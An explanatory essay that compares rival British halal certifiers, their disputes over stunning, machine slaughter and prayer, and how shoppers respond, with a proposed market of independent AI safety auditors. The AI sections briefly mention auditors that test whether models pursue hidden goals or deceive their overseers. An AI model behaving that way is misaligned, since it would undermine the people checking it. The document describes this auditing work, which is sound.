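# Rival halal certifiers and what they suggest for a pool of AI safety auditors

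## Certifying what buyers cannot check

In halal certification, an outside body inspects food, judges it against Islamic dietary law and licenses a label for the packet or shop window. In Britain and many other countries, private certifiers compete for this work. They apply different rules and inspect with different rigour, so a product that passes with one can fail with another. Governments and AI companies now propose a roughly similar market for artificial intelligence, in which several independent auditors would assess the safety of the most advanced systems. Those auditors could also reach conflicting verdicts, and the halal trade has some thirty years of experience with the consequences.

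A shopper in an English city might find halal chicken with the logo of the Halal Food Authority (HFA) at a supermarket and with the label of the Halal Monitoring Committee (HMC) at a butcher nearby. Both bodies require slaughter by hand and a blessing for each animal, but they disagree about stunning, which means making an animal unconscious before slaughter. The HFA's *FAQs* allow poultry to be stunned with an electric shock in a water bath if an official veterinary surgeon confirms that the shock does not kill the birds. The HMC's *Your guide to joining HMC* (2021) allows no stunning at all. If the supermarket chicken was stunned in a water bath, it can be halal under the HFA's rules but not under the HMC's, even if every inspector did the job perfectly.

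Shoppers will rarely see the two side by side. An HMC-certified shop may stock only HMC-approved meat, and supermarkets seem to sell little or no unstunned halal chicken. *Results of the 2024 FSA Slaughter Sector Survey in England and Wales* (2024), from Defra, the British ministry for food and farming, covers every slaughterhouse at work in one week of February 2024. Halal plants stunned about 3.5 million chickens that week and slaughtered about 454,000 without stunning. Supermarkets took 11% of the domestic meat from the stunned birds and, as far as the plants reported, none from the unstunned birds. Halal Focus, a trade news site, carried the HFA's announcement of a separate "Traditional Halal" mark for meat from unstunned animals, so a careful shopper also has to know which HFA mark is on the packet.

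Halal means permitted under Islamic law, and haram means forbidden. For meat, the rules cover the animal, the slaughter and the handling afterwards. The Halal Food Authority's *Definition Of Halal* cites the Quran's prohibition of carrion, blood, pork and animals over which someone has invoked a name other than God's. The ban on carrion makes stunning before slaughter a religious question. An animal killed by the stun is carrion, and its meat cannot be made halal. The HFA therefore accepts only a stun from which the animal would recover within minutes. Handling matters because contact with haram food can make halal food haram, which is why the HMC requires an existing restaurant to clean its pans and change its frying oil before it can join.

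### From application to label

A certifier is a body that inspects a product or process against a standard and licenses a label. AHDB's *Halal certification for UK meat processors and exporters*, a guide from the levy-funded board that supports British farming, describes the usual process. Once the certifier has processed a business's application, the two sides agree on a fee, the range of products and a schedule of audits. Inspectors visit the site, the certifier reviews the documents, and the business corrects any shortcomings. The certifier then passes or fails the business. A business that passes agrees to continuing supervision or further audits, and it can usually put the certifier's logo on its products. The logo is a registered trademark, and the Halal Food Authority's *Authorized Uses of the HFA Logo* permits its use only under a contract.

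Much of what a certifier sells is how closely it monitors a business after certifying it. In slaughterhouses, an inspector from the Halal Monitoring Committee (HMC) audits production and labels each product individually. A butcher or takeaway that wants to join must clear out all non-HMC meat, clean the premises thoroughly and then pass two weeks of monitoring before it receives a certificate and a yellow sticker for the window. After that, a monitor makes at least four random visits a week. In 2021 HMC charged shops £80 to join and £62.50 a month. The monthly fee works out at about £3.60 a visit and also has to cover labels and administration, so the visits must be short unless other income helps to pay for them.

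Both organisations depend on fees from the businesses they inspect, although neither distributes profits to owners. Under the Halal Food Authority's *Fee Policy*, a client owes an audit fee and an annual certification fee, and the total depends on its industry, sites, range of products and number of employees. Meat producers may pay more because they need continuous supervision. The HMC is a registered charity, and the HFA passes its surplus to a charity, according to its *HFA Corporate and Financial Governance*.

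Certifiers are easy to confuse with standards and accreditors. A standard is the set of written rules that a certifier or auditor judges against. An accreditor is a body that approves certifiers, or a government that recognises their certificates. The Halal Food Authority (HFA), for example, is a certifier. Its *Our International Accreditation & Recognitions* lists standards including Malaysia's MS 1500, a Gulf standard and one from the standards institute of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim-majority states. The HFA's accreditors include agencies in the United Arab Emirates and Turkey, and the Malaysian and Singaporean religious authorities recognise its certificates.

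A halal certifier needs no accreditation to certify products for sale within Britain. *Halal food marketing* (Fuseini, Hadley and Knowles, 2020), a survey of British certifiers, notes that anyone can set up a certification body without particular qualifications. AHDB counts more than 20 such bodies, of which only a handful have approval to issue export certificates for markets such as Malaysia or the Middle East. A British processor can also forgo certification and print a generic halal logo that nobody owns. Defra reports that, of the 51 slaughterhouses that used stunning for halal slaughter in the week of the official survey, 30 had an outside certifier, six certified themselves, and 15 named no certifier or left the question blank.

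### Credence goods

A shopper can judge a chicken's size and price before paying, but its tenderness and flavour only by eating it. Economists call goods search goods when buyers can judge what matters by inspection, and experience goods when they have to use them to find out. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence qualities for worthwhile qualities that a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use and can assess only with additional, costly information (quoted in *Contesting Fake News*, Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023). Darby and Karni's example was the removal of an appendix. The patient may feel well afterwards whether or not the operation was necessary, and only an examination of the organ would show whether it was diseased.

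A credence good is one whose relevant quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, and halal meat is a good example. A cook cannot tell from a chicken breast whether the slaughterman said the blessing, or whether the bird was still alive when he cut it. DNA tests can reveal pork in a product that should contain none, but no test on the finished meat can show whether the blessing was said. A dishonest seller could therefore charge the halal price for ordinary chicken for years without giving customers any reason to complain.

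Kenc, in *From Ontological to Epistemic–Institutional Halal*, argues that when production was local, people could inspect it themselves or ask a scholar they trusted. Industrial processing and long supply chains ended that, and certifiers took over the checking. *Religious values informing halal meat production and the control and delivery* describes Muslim consumers who would still rather deal with a Muslim butcher whose reputation they know. They rely on a person instead of a logo, but they haven't seen the slaughter any more than supermarket customers have.

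The label shifts the buyer's trust from the seller to someone who was at the slaughterhouse and does not profit directly from selling the chicken. But the buyer cannot watch the inspector work, so the quality of the certification is also hard to judge, both before and after the purchase. The buyer can read the certifier's published rules, ask around about its reputation and, for some certifiers, find out who accredits it. If two certifiers disagree, the buyer cannot test the meat to find out which is right.

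### AI safety auditors

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models run the leading chatbots and coding agents; they write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the class to systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests, so a model leaves it as newer ones overtake it. The paper recommends that auditors look into the dangers of criminals using a model for cyberattacks, a model harming its own users by pursuing the wrong goal, thieves stealing the model or its users' data, and social effects such as addiction.

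An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers may measure what a model can do by giving it hacking exercises and counting how many it completes. They may test what it tends to do by putting it in a situation where it would benefit from deceiving its user and seeing whether it does. Besides running evaluations, an auditor may check a company's factual claims, such as how much computing power it used for training, or review the records of how it decided a model was ready for release.

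An AI safety auditor is an organisation that assesses an AI developer's models, safeguards or safety practices and is independent of that developer. METR, an American non-profit, studies how far AI agents can get with long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for models that pursue hidden goals or deceive the people overseeing them. Governments also test models, through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both bodies with finding, before release, safety problems that the developers then addressed.

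Unlike halal certifiers, these auditors do not license a mark that a developer can put on its product. They publish their findings in their own reports, or the developer includes them in the system card, a document describing a new model and its risks. Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives an auditor more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and how much of it is published. Several US bills would formalise the role by having government license private auditors.

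The people who might rely on an auditor's verdict want it for different purposes:

- Business customers, and government agencies that buy AI, have to decide whether to build on a model. Few of them have the staff to test one properly, so a shared assessment would save them work that they might otherwise do badly or skip.
- Insurers have to set a price for cover or refuse it. Some already exclude harm from AI, because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood.
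- Investors want to know what liabilities they are taking on.
- Regulators and other policymakers need to find out whether the safeguards that a company has promised exist.
- The public bears part of the risk whether or not it uses the product, and it has the least means of checking anything.

The list follows Brundage and colleagues, who advocate more auditing. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger audit market. That is a reason to be careful with the paper's claims about how much good audits would do, but it matters less for the simpler point that these groups need information they cannot produce themselves.

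For most buyers, many aspects of an AI model's safety are credence qualities, meaning that buyers cannot judge them even after using the model. A company that uses a model soon learns whether the code it writes works, but not whether it would help a stranger plan a cyberattack or whether the developer guards its systems well enough to keep thieves out. A careless developer can therefore make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less, just as a seller of falsely labelled chicken has an advantage over an honest butcher. Brundage and colleagues warn that careful developers tend to lose out in such a market.

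If several auditors can assess the same AI system and disagree, which of the effects seen among halal certifiers should we expect? Those effects include how conflicting labels affect buyers' confidence, how sellers choose among certifiers, and what changes when a government or an accreditor decides which certifiers count. Some may depend on features of the food trade that AI does not share.

The comparison is about market structure, specifically who pays, who inspects, and who can check the inspector. It provides no basis for judging whether stunned meat is halal or whether the HFA or the HMC reads Islamic law correctly. A certifier is not better just because it is stricter, and a Muslim who follows either one is making a religious judgement that economics cannot correct.

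## Why halal certifiers disagree

Two halal certifiers can reach different verdicts on the same product for four reasons:

- Their rules differ. One accepts a method of slaughter that the other forbids.
- Their scope differs. One certifies only the slaughter, while the other follows the meat to the shop or restaurant.
- They inspect with different rigour. One keeps an inspector in the slaughterhouse all day, while the other sends someone once a month and misses more.
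- One of them makes an error. Its inspector overlooks a dead bird, for example, or passes a dirty production line as clean.

Halal certifiers can disagree over rules or over findings. They disagree over rules when they accept the same facts but apply different standards, because their rules or scope differ. They disagree over findings when they apply the same standard but reach different conclusions about the facts, because they differ in rigour or make errors. Better inspection can reduce disagreement over findings, but it cannot settle a disagreement over rules, because certifiers who know exactly how an animal died may still differ about whether its meat is halal. The main disputes in the halal trade are all about rules, and they concern stunning, machine slaughter, the spoken prayer and slaughter by Jews or Christians.

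### Stunning

The Quran's ban on carrion (5:3) covers animals that died from strangling, a violent blow or a fall, but not an injured animal that someone slaughters correctly before it dies. Certifiers that accept stunning conclude that the animal must be alive at the cut but need not be conscious. They therefore approve "reversible" stunning, from which the animal would recover if nobody cut its throat. They also cite a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that tells Muslims to slaughter well, sharpen the blade and spare the animal suffering. *The compatibility of modern slaughter techniques with Halal slaughter* (Fuseini, Wotton and colleagues, 2017) sets out the argument that the Prophet used the best practice of his day, so Muslims now should adopt methods that science has shown to be kinder.

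Opponents of stunning draw the opposite conclusion from the Prophet's example. Harvey (2010), in *Certification of Halal Meat in the UK*, interviewed the leaders of the Halal Monitoring Committee (HMC) and the Halal Food Authority (HFA). Yunus Dudhwala, the HMC's chairman, argued that the Prophet could have stunned animals with a stone if that had been a better way. Opponents also believe that stunning hurts animals, kills some before the cut and leaves more blood in the carcass. The Quran forbids consuming flowing blood.

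The evidence is against certifiers who object to stunning because they believe it reduces blood loss. The review by Fuseini and colleagues cites a comparison of 440 lambs that found no significant difference in blood loss whether the animals were slaughtered without stunning, given an electric stun to the head before the cut, or given the same stun after it. The review favours stunning, but that doesn't affect the measurements it cites.

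The worry about carrion is harder to dismiss, at least for poultry. Sheep still have a normal heartbeat after a head-only stun, but a water-bath stun can kill a bird by disturbing its heart, depending on the current and other factors. Checking each bird is hardly possible in a plant that handles thousands an hour.

Pain is difficult to measure. Fuseini and colleagues knew of no scientific evidence that stunning is painful, although they cite critics who point to broken bones in water baths. They also cite research showing that slaughter without stunning hurts. Britain's Food Standards Agency has found no clear evidence that slaughter without stunning causes more breaches of welfare rules, according to Hyphen's *No clear evidence non-stun slaughter causes more welfare breaches, FSA finds* (2026). But the number of breaches doesn't measure pain, so the finding doesn't settle which method hurts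 more.

Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, and certifiers' disagreements partly follow the divisions between them. *Halal Criteria Versus Conventional Slaughter Technology* contrasts Malaysia, which follows the Shafi'i school and accepts stunning, with Pakistan, which follows the Hanafi school and rejects it. The schools explain only part of the difference. Pakistan's national standard is an edited version of one shared by Muslim-majority states, and its editors removed a clause that allowed stunning out of necessity. The Punjab Food Authority (2023) gives the partly practical reason that Pakistan has always prohibited stunning and built its whole industry without it.

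The HMC's position is also less absolute than its label suggests. Dudhwala told Harvey that most scholars consider a stunned animal halal if it is still alive when it is correctly slaughtered. The HMC still refuses to certify the meat, because it considers stunning highly detestable in Islamic law and fears that some animals will die from it and enter the market as carrion. It defends the refusal as a precaution that makes its meat acceptable to as many Muslims as possible.

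Surveys of British Islamic scholars appear to contradict each other. In 2009 the HMC commissioned a survey of 282 scholars, of whom 90% rejected electric stunning for poultry and 85% rejected it for large animals. *The perception and acceptability of pre-slaughter and post-slaughter stunning for Halal production* (Fuseini, Wotton and colleagues, 2017) found that 60 of the 63 scholars who answered would regard meat from a stunned animal as halal. But the question specified that the stun did not kill or injure the animal or impair bleeding. Opponents doubt these very points, and 58% of the scholars had not known that reversible methods existed. A quarter of the 60 added that stunning was itself prohibited, even though the meat would be halal.

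Neither survey reliably measures scholarly opinion. The HMC had a stake in the result, and more than half of the organisations that Fuseini and colleagues approached never replied. Still, the answers suggest that some of the opposition rests on doubts about what stunning does to the animal, which evidence could ease. AHDB, the levy-funded farming board, helped develop a scheme in which abattoirs demonstrate that head-only stunning does not kill sheep. Halal Focus reported that the HMC sent representatives to the launch, but the HMC still certifies no stunned meat.

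### Machine slaughter and the spoken prayer

In a mechanised poultry plant, chickens hang upside down from a moving line and a fixed blade cuts their throats. Al-Kawthari, a scholar who answers questions on Islamic law, describes lines that kill up to 140 birds a minute. He cites Hanafi jurists for three conditions of halal slaughter: a sharp tool must cut most of the four main vessels in the neck, the slaughterer must pronounce the name of God, and he must be a Muslim or one of the "People of the Book" (Jews and Christians). A well-adjusted blade can make the required cut, but it is less clear who the slaughterer is and whether the prayer covers every bird.

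Some defenders of mechanical slaughter argue that the person who presses the switch is the slaughterer. They cite a rule that setting a knife in place with the intention of slaughter is enough. The Halal Monitoring Committee's *The Law of Shari'ah Regarding Mechanical Slaughter* (2017) argues that this rule belongs to the law of hunting, and that jurists cannot extend it by analogy to livestock already in someone's possession.

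The tasmiya is a short prayer that names God. The Quran (6:121) tells Muslims not to eat from animals unless God's name was mentioned over them. IslamQA's *A Research on Mechanical Slaughter* infers that each bird needs its own prayer, so one recitation at the start cannot cover the thousands that follow. Al-Mawrid's *Different Questions About Shari'ah Compliant Slaughtering* accepts a single prayer when the animals follow each other so quickly that repeating it becomes impractical and artificial, as long as the butcher intends it for all of them.

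Mufti Ikram ul Haq, whose work Fuseini and colleagues summarise, takes a position in between. He reasons from Hanafi law that one prayer can cover many birds if they are all present and a single press of a button kills them all at once. No existing plant works that way. The HFA's solution was once to station Muslim slaughtermen beside the machine to recite at its pace. On a line that kills 140 birds a minute, they would have to say more than two prayers a second between them.

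The schools of law also differ, but a certifier's school is not enough to predict its rules. The Hanafi, Maliki and Hanbali schools require the prayer at slaughter and the Shafi'i school does not, so a Shafi'i certifier might be expected to accept machines more easily. Yet Malaysia, which is largely Shafi'i, once allowed machine slaughter and then removed it from its standard, while ul Haq found that Hanafi law could allow it under some conditions.

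The HFA stopped certifying machine slaughter on 3 March 2014. Butt explained the decision for the Halal Food Foundation, the HFA's charitable arm, in *Stunning and the Abandonment of Mechanical Slaughter*. She wrote that many scholars around the world accept the method, but that monitoring it had proved difficult and complex. The HFA had changed a rule because of a problem with inspection. A certifier with more inspectors, or more confidence in them, could read the same scriptures the same way and still allow machines.

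### Slaughter by Jews or Christians

Certifiers that accept Jewish or Christian slaughtermen rely on Quran 5:5, which permits Muslims to eat the food of the People of the Book. Opponents accept the verse, but some British scholars argue that it no longer covers many of today's Jews and Christians because they do not devoutly practise their religion.

In the 2017 survey of scholars by Fuseini and colleagues, 36% agreed that a Jew or Christian could slaughter if no Muslim was available. Most of these scholars added that the person must be practising and must say the tasmiya, and 17% of them would accept Jewish but not Christian slaughter. The HFA allowed slaughter by Jews and Christians until 2013, so meat produced the same way could have passed under its rules in 2012 and failed in 2014.

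### What British certifiers require

The best source on British certifiers is a 2020 survey by Fuseini and colleagues. They knew of 16 certifiers and contacted 15, leaving out one that certified no meat plants. Nine completed an online questionnaire between August 2018 and April 2019, including the four largest. The researchers estimated that the six that did not respond had a smaller combined output than any one of those four. The survey therefore covers most of the certified market, but it records what certifiers said they require, not what happens in the plants.

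Six of the nine accept stunning if it does not kill the animal, and three reject all stunning. Six require hand slaughter for poultry, while three also accept machines. Their answers fall into three groups of equal size:

| Certifiers | Stunning | Slaughter of poultry |
|---|---|---|
| Halal Monitoring Committee, Halal Assure-IP, European Halal Development Agency | Never | By hand |
| Halal Food Authority, Halal Certification Organisation, Halal Regulatory Commission | If non-lethal | By hand |
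| Halal Consultations, Halal Food Safety UK, Halal Monitoring Board | If non-lethal | By hand or machine |

No certifier accepts machine slaughter but rejects stunning. British law may be part of the reason, since the government's guidance, *Halal and kosher slaughter*, requires a hand-held knife for bleeding.

The three certifiers that oppose stunning could each give more than one reason. Two said that it might kill the animal before slaughter, while blood loss, meat quality, pain and the Prophet's example were each mentioned once. The six that accept stunning usually allow head-only electric stunning for sheep and cattle and a water bath for poultry. The Halal Regulatory Commission also accepts a head-to-body shock, which passes through the heart and generally kills the animal. This is hard to reconcile with its answer that the animal must survive the stun.

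The answers on prayer are also inconsistent. All nine certifiers said that only a Muslim may recite the tasmiya and perform the slaughter, yet two also ticked an answer that allows a Jew or Christian to recite it. Elsewhere in the paper, Fuseini and colleagues name only Halal Consultations as approving slaughter by Jews or Christians. All nine require a spoken prayer and reject both a recording and an inscription on the blade as substitutes.

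Fees range from a few hundred pounds to tens of thousands a year for each production site. According to the survey paper, the HFA charges about £2,000 per site, plus the cost of supervision and unannounced audits. The HMC charges 2p per kilogram of certified meat, or £2,000 for 100 tonnes. Ireland's Department of Halal Certification charges €500 per site and €300 per product.

The market now has more than 20 certifiers, more than at the time of the survey. AHDB's list for meat processors choosing a certifier covers seven of the main ones and gives their positions on stunning. Six accept it: the HFA, the Halal Certification Organisation, Halal Consultations, Halal Food Safety, RACS and The Halal Approval Global. Only the HMC rejects it. The list omits Halal Assure-IP and the European Halal Development Agency, which opposed stunning in the survey, so it doesn't show whether they have changed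 their positions.

### Scope, rigour and error

Halal certifiers can disagree because they differ in scope. The HMC monitors butchers and restaurants as well as slaughterhouses, while a certificate for a slaughterhouse alone does not cover what a butcher later does with the meat. If a shop mixes certified lamb with meat from an unknown supplier, the slaughterhouse certificate can still be correct, but a certifier that covers the shop should object.

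Certifiers differ in how rigorously they supervise slaughterhouses. In the 2020 survey, five of the nine certifiers said they supervise abattoirs throughout production, one said it does so periodically, for example once a month, and one said it requires no supervision. No answers are printed for the other two, so their practice is unknown. A certifier that visits monthly has little chance of noticing a missed prayer.

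Routine DNA testing for pork is another difference in rigour. Six certifiers do none. The other three use accredited outside laboratories.

Certifiers can disagree about pork contamination because their rules differ or because their findings do. *Halal Meat Fraud and Safety Issues in the UK* (Fuseini, Wotton and colleagues, 2017) explains that some certifiers approve factories that process pork and halal food on the same equipment, provided that workers clean it thoroughly in between. Others have a stricter rule and refuse, because traces might remain. Tests have also found pork DNA in halal-labelled savoury beef pastries from a British plant that used the same equipment for pork and halal food. No certifier's rules allow pork in halal food, so an inspector who passed that line as clean would have made a mistaken finding.

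Critics have accused some of the main British certifiers of letting abattoirs play a recording in place of the spoken prayer. All nine certifiers in the survey reject the practice. If it happens in a plant that one of them has certified, the cause is poor inspection rather than a difference in rules.

### One lamb, two verdicts

The HFA, founded in 1994, and the HMC, founded in 2003, are the oldest British certifiers, and between them they certify most of the food businesses that have a halal certificate. Suppose both assess the same lamb. A worker stuns it by applying electric tongs to its head, and it loses consciousness while its heart keeps beating. A Muslim slaughterman says the tasmiya, cuts its throat by hand with a sharp knife and lets the blood drain. Stunning before halal slaughter is common. In its survey week in February 2024, Defra found that slaughterhouses in England and Wales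 used halal slaughter with stunning for 54% of all sheep and halal slaughter without stunning for 28%.

The HFA and the HMC agree on every fact about how the lamb died, but only the HFA would certify it. The HFA's rules allow non-lethal electric tongs for sheep, and the slaughterman did everything else they require. The lamb also seems to meet the key criteria in the Halal Monitoring Committee's *HMC Criteria for Halal*, which include a live and healthy animal, a Muslim slaughterman, a prayer for each animal and a cut by hand through at least three of the four main vessels. But the lamb was stunned, and in 2015 the HMC told Fuseini and colleagues that it did not expect ever to certify stunned animals.

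Small changes to the example produce different kinds of disagreement. If the current was too strong and the lamb died before the cut, its meat is carrion and both certifiers should reject it. If an HFA inspector passed it anyway, that would be an error. If nobody from the HFA was there to see it, the problem would be a lack of rigour. If the worker never used the tongs, both certifiers could pass the lamb. The halal meat seller Saffron Alley already offers unstunned lamb under HFA certification.

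In the original case, the HFA and the HMC disagree because they apply different rules. The HFA checks whether the slaughter was valid with stunning allowed, and the HMC checks whether it was valid without any stunning. Each applies its own published rule correctly, so calling them "inconsistent" is misleading. That word would fit a certifier that passed one stunned lamb and failed another just like it, or two certifiers that shared a standard but disagreed about the same animal. Dudhwala's concession narrows the disagreement further, since the HMC can refuse to certify a lamb without holding that its meat is forbidden.

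The two certifiers don't contradict each other, but the word "halal" on a packet is ambiguous because they apply different rules. A shopper who sees the word and hears that another certifier would have refused the product could reasonably think they do, and may not know that the rules differ. The HMC adds to the confusion by describing its criteria as universal and accepted by all. Clearer labels could remove the ambiguity without either body changing its religious position, but they would not address a missed prayer or a dead bird.

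American certifiers disagree about whether having several standards is a problem. Al-Mahmood and Fraser (2023), in *Perceived challenges in implementing halal standards by halal certifying bodies*, interviewed representatives of six of the 11 certifiers they found in the United States. Three saw no problem with having several standards. The large certifier and the two mid-sized ones thought it important to work with different standards because they serve exporters, and importing countries have different requirements. The three small certifiers write their own, stricter rules for the domestic market. They reject slaughter by Jews or Christians and the use of stunning, both of which the bigger certifiers accept.

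The interviews covered one person at each of six organisations, and all five certifiers that declined to take part were mid-sized, so the even split may not reflect the whole industry. The interviews show that customers, as well as scripture and schools of law, can influence which standard a certifier uses. Most interviewees also said that the many different logos came from competition between brands, not from the lack of a common standard.

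All six nevertheless wanted a universal minimum standard, which would be difficult to agree on. If it allowed stunning, strict certifiers could still demand more, so the lamb could still pass with one body and fail with another. Banning stunning would exclude most of the halal meat Britain now produces.

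## What buyers do when labels conflict

As long as certifiers keep different standards, people who buy halal food have to decide what to make of several labels. They can respond in four ways:

- Learn the differences. The buyer finds out what each certifier requires and accepts only labels that match their own beliefs.
- Treat all labels alike. Any halal logo will do.
- Rely on a trusted shop or community. The buyer goes to a butcher they know, or one that friends recommend, and pays less attention to logos.
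- Leave the market. The buyer stops eating meat, or stops insisting that it be halal.

One person can do more than one of these, such as checking logos in a supermarket but not at the local butcher's. Researchers have rarely asked shoppers directly about conflicting labels, so most of the evidence comes from studies of slightly different questions.

### Learning the differences

Some British Muslims know the certifiers and choose among them. *The influence of religiosity on food choice among British Muslims*, a qualitative study, describes people who regarded the Halal Monitoring Committee (HMC) as the "gold standard" and gave less weight to a restaurant sign that just read "halal". Most of the faith leaders in the study accepted only HMC-certified food. One said that if a place had no HMC certificate, he would ask the owner or staff where the meat came from and whether they understood the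 difference between stunned and unstunned meat, even if people he knew had told him the place was reputable.

Faith leaders are not typical shoppers, since they know the rules well and feel responsible for getting them right. They pick one strict certifier and ignore the rest, which is simpler than comparing standards because they need to know about one body instead of 20. This suits buyers who want the strictest rules, but a buyer who accepts stunned meat gives up most supermarket chicken for no religious gain.

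Are the differences worth learning for anyone else? Hopkins (2024), in *Three Economic Essays on the U.S. Meat and Poultry Industries*, surveyed 507 practising Muslims in the United States, where more than 20 halal certifiers operate. All of them had bought halal meat in the previous 12 months and did most of their household's grocery shopping. Hopkins asked them to imagine a single national halal certificate and select the standards it should include:

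| Standard | Share of buyers who selected it |
|---|---|
| Muslim slaughterers | 58% |
| Slaughter by hand | 53% |
| A spoken blessing for each animal | 36% |
| No stunning | 35% |
| Slaughter by machine | 19% |
| Jewish or Christian slaughterers | 14% |

American buyers disagree about the same rules as the certifiers, and many of them have a reason to care which rules a logo represents. Only about a third of those surveyed asked for a ban on stunning, the issue that most clearly separates the two main British certifiers. The sample may not represent all American Muslims, because about a third of respondents were converts, and Hopkins notes that recent converts may have different preferences from people raised Muslim.

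Hopkins also measured which features of a national certificate mattered most. Each question showed respondents three of seven features, and they picked the most and the least important. Hopkins used the answers to estimate each feature's share of total importance. The halal standards themselves came first, with 22%, followed by who or what must be certified, with 18%. The information available to buyers got 11%, and cost came last, with 9%.

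Buyers care twice as much about the rules as about information, which makes sense because a buyer who can count on one national label to have the right rules doesn't need to study them. Hopkins compares the halal market with American organic food before the government introduced a national organic label, when shoppers had to spend time finding out what each competing label required. The low score for cost is less convincing, because nobody in the survey had to pay. In earlier interviews, buyers had worried that a new certificate would make halal meat even more expensive.

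Learning each certifier's rules helps buyers only when the certifiers disagree about rules. SBS News' *What is halal certification and why is there debate about it?* describes a factual dispute in Australia between a national council of imams and AFIC, another Muslim organisation that also certifies halal food. The council had a report in which vets, cardiologists and anaesthetists concluded that certain stunned chickens were clinically dead, with no heartbeat, breathing or reflexes. If they were right, Muslims had long been eating carrion in the belief that it was halal. AFIC raised concerns about the report.

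The imams' council thought the problem affected only a few plants, but those plants process a large share of Australia's poultry. A shopper could know both organisations' standards in detail and still not know whether the birds were alive when the slaughterman cut their throats.

### Treating all labels alike

The clearest evidence that buyers treat labels alike comes from a choice experiment in Malaysia, reported in *Do different halal certificates have different impacts on Muslims?* (Kawata and Salman, 2020). Participants chose between packets of instant coffee that differed in a few respects, and the researchers inferred how much each feature was worth to them. A single company made the coffee in six countries, and each packet had either the halal logo of the country where it was made or no logo. The Malaysian Muslims who took part were familiar only with the Malaysian logo, yet they valued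 the certificates from all six countries almost equally.

Kawata and Salman take this as evidence that Muslims see halal as a religious concept rather than a commercial one. If certificates were like brands, they argue, buyers would pay more for some than for others. A certificate that simply means God permits the food should be worth the same whether it comes from Malaysia, Japan or Brazil.

But the buyers may have been unable to tell the certifiers apart. An unfamiliar logo shows that somebody certified the coffee, but not who or how carefully. Buyers who know nothing about five certifiers have no reason to prefer any of them. This explanation doesn't quite account for the Malaysian logo, which was apparently one of the six. People who were unsure about foreign certifiers should have paid noticeably more for the one they knew. Perhaps they assumed that the authorities would not let a worthless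 certificate into Malaysian shops.

Coffee is also a weak test because it involves no slaughter. The disputes about stunning, machines and prayer don't arise, so a strict buyer has little reason to reject a lenient certifier's logo. A better test would use chicken and tell half the participants how the certifiers' rules differ. If the values stayed equal, the religious explanation would look much stronger.

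Kono and Chiba got a similar result with ice cream from Hokkaido, Japan. They found no significant difference in Malaysian consumers' trust between Malaysian and Japanese halal certification, though their survey could have missed a modest one. Malaysia's halal agency, JAKIM, also recognises two Japanese certifiers, so buyers who knew this could rely on JAKIM's judgement instead of forming their own opinion of either certifier.

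A study in Vienna suggests that buyers respond more to a logo than to a description of what it stands for. Meixner, Friedl and Hartl (2018), in *Preferences for Attributes of Halal Meat*, asked 116 people with an Islamic background to rank ten cards, each picturing a packet of chicken breast. The packets differed in whether they had a halal logo, whether they had the words "Halal slaughtered", whether the chicken was Austrian or foreign, and whether it cost €3.50, €5.50 or €7.50 a kilo.

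On average, a logo moved a packet up by about two and a half places. The words "Halal slaughtered" moved it up by less than one place, and Austrian origin by a little over one. Raising the price from €3.50 to €5.50 made almost no difference, but a further rise to €7.50 moved a packet down by about two-thirds of a place. The rankings of 47 participants did not fit the assumption that a lower price is always better. Some of these participants may have distrusted very cheap halal chicken, though the experiment did not test this.

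The words described the slaughter more directly than the logo did, so the logo's advantage suggests that many buyers look for a symbol without asking what it certifies. They may also have thought, reasonably, that anyone can print two words on a packet. But Meixner and colleagues tested only one logo. Austria has many, and the experiment cannot show whether participants would have treated them all alike.

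### Relying on a trusted shop or community

*Muslim consumer trust in halal meat status and control in Belgium* (Bonne and Verbeke, 2008) reports a summer 2006 survey of 367 Belgian Muslims about whom they trusted to monitor halal meat and to inform them about it. Respondents generally had most confidence in Islamic institutions and especially in the Islamic butcher, even though certification is meant to free buyers from having to trust the seller.

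Part of the explanation may be religious. Meixner and colleagues cite a view that meat sold by a Muslim is always trustworthy, even if nobody has said it is halal. A buyer who holds this view can decide whether to trust the meat by finding out who owns the shop.

A later survey suggests that Belgian buyers want both a trusted butcher and a label. For *Credence quality coordination and consumers' willingness-to-pay for certified halal labelled meat*, Verbeke, Rutsaert and colleagues (2013) surveyed 202 Muslims. More of them were willing to pay extra for labelled meat at an Islamic butcher's than at a supermarket, and the average premium was 13%. Buyers who distrusted the halal status of meat were more likely to pay extra at the butcher's, but so were those who thought a certified label was important. If the butcher were a substitute for the label, the people who cared most about labels should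 have had less reason to pay extra there.

Women, and people who had adapted more to Belgian culture, were more willing to buy certified meat in a supermarket rather than from a butcher. They wanted adequate checks and a guarantee that the shop would keep halal meat separate from other meat. Trust in a butcher may therefore matter less to later generations, although a single survey cannot show a change over time.

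Some American buyers travel for hours to reach a shop they trust. Hopkins, McKendree and Ortega (2023), in *Avoiding Fraudulent Meat*, interviewed 12 Muslim buyers of halal meat in the Midwest. Some lived within half an hour of their preferred shop, but others travelled three to six hours each way, and a few crossed the country two to four times a year to stock up. The researchers recruited the buyers at five halal shops, so they would have missed anyone who had given up because the journey was too long.

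The three researchers then designed a choice experiment to measure how much a trusted shop is worth. Each participant would compare their usual shop with an imaginary one. The imaginary shop could have a halal certificate for the products, for the whole store, for both or for neither. The journey there could be 25% shorter, 25% longer or the same. The participant might have no relationship with the retailer, the same relationship as with their current retailer, or an ideal relationship with a retailer as trustworthy, friendly and open as they could imagine.

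The researchers measured how much buyers valued an assurance by how much extra travel time they would accept to get it. Someone who would drive 25% longer for a trusted retailer but not for a certificate, for example, values the retailer more. The researchers used percentages because ten extra minutes would matter a lot to someone who lives around the corner from a shop and little to someone who drives for six hours.

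The experiment could have shown directly whether buyers would give up a certificate for a butcher they trust. But the conference paper contains no results, only an offer to supply them on request, and Hopkins left the experiment out of the 2024 dissertation. The interviews show that some people travel far for a trusted shop, but not how far they would go for a certificate alone.

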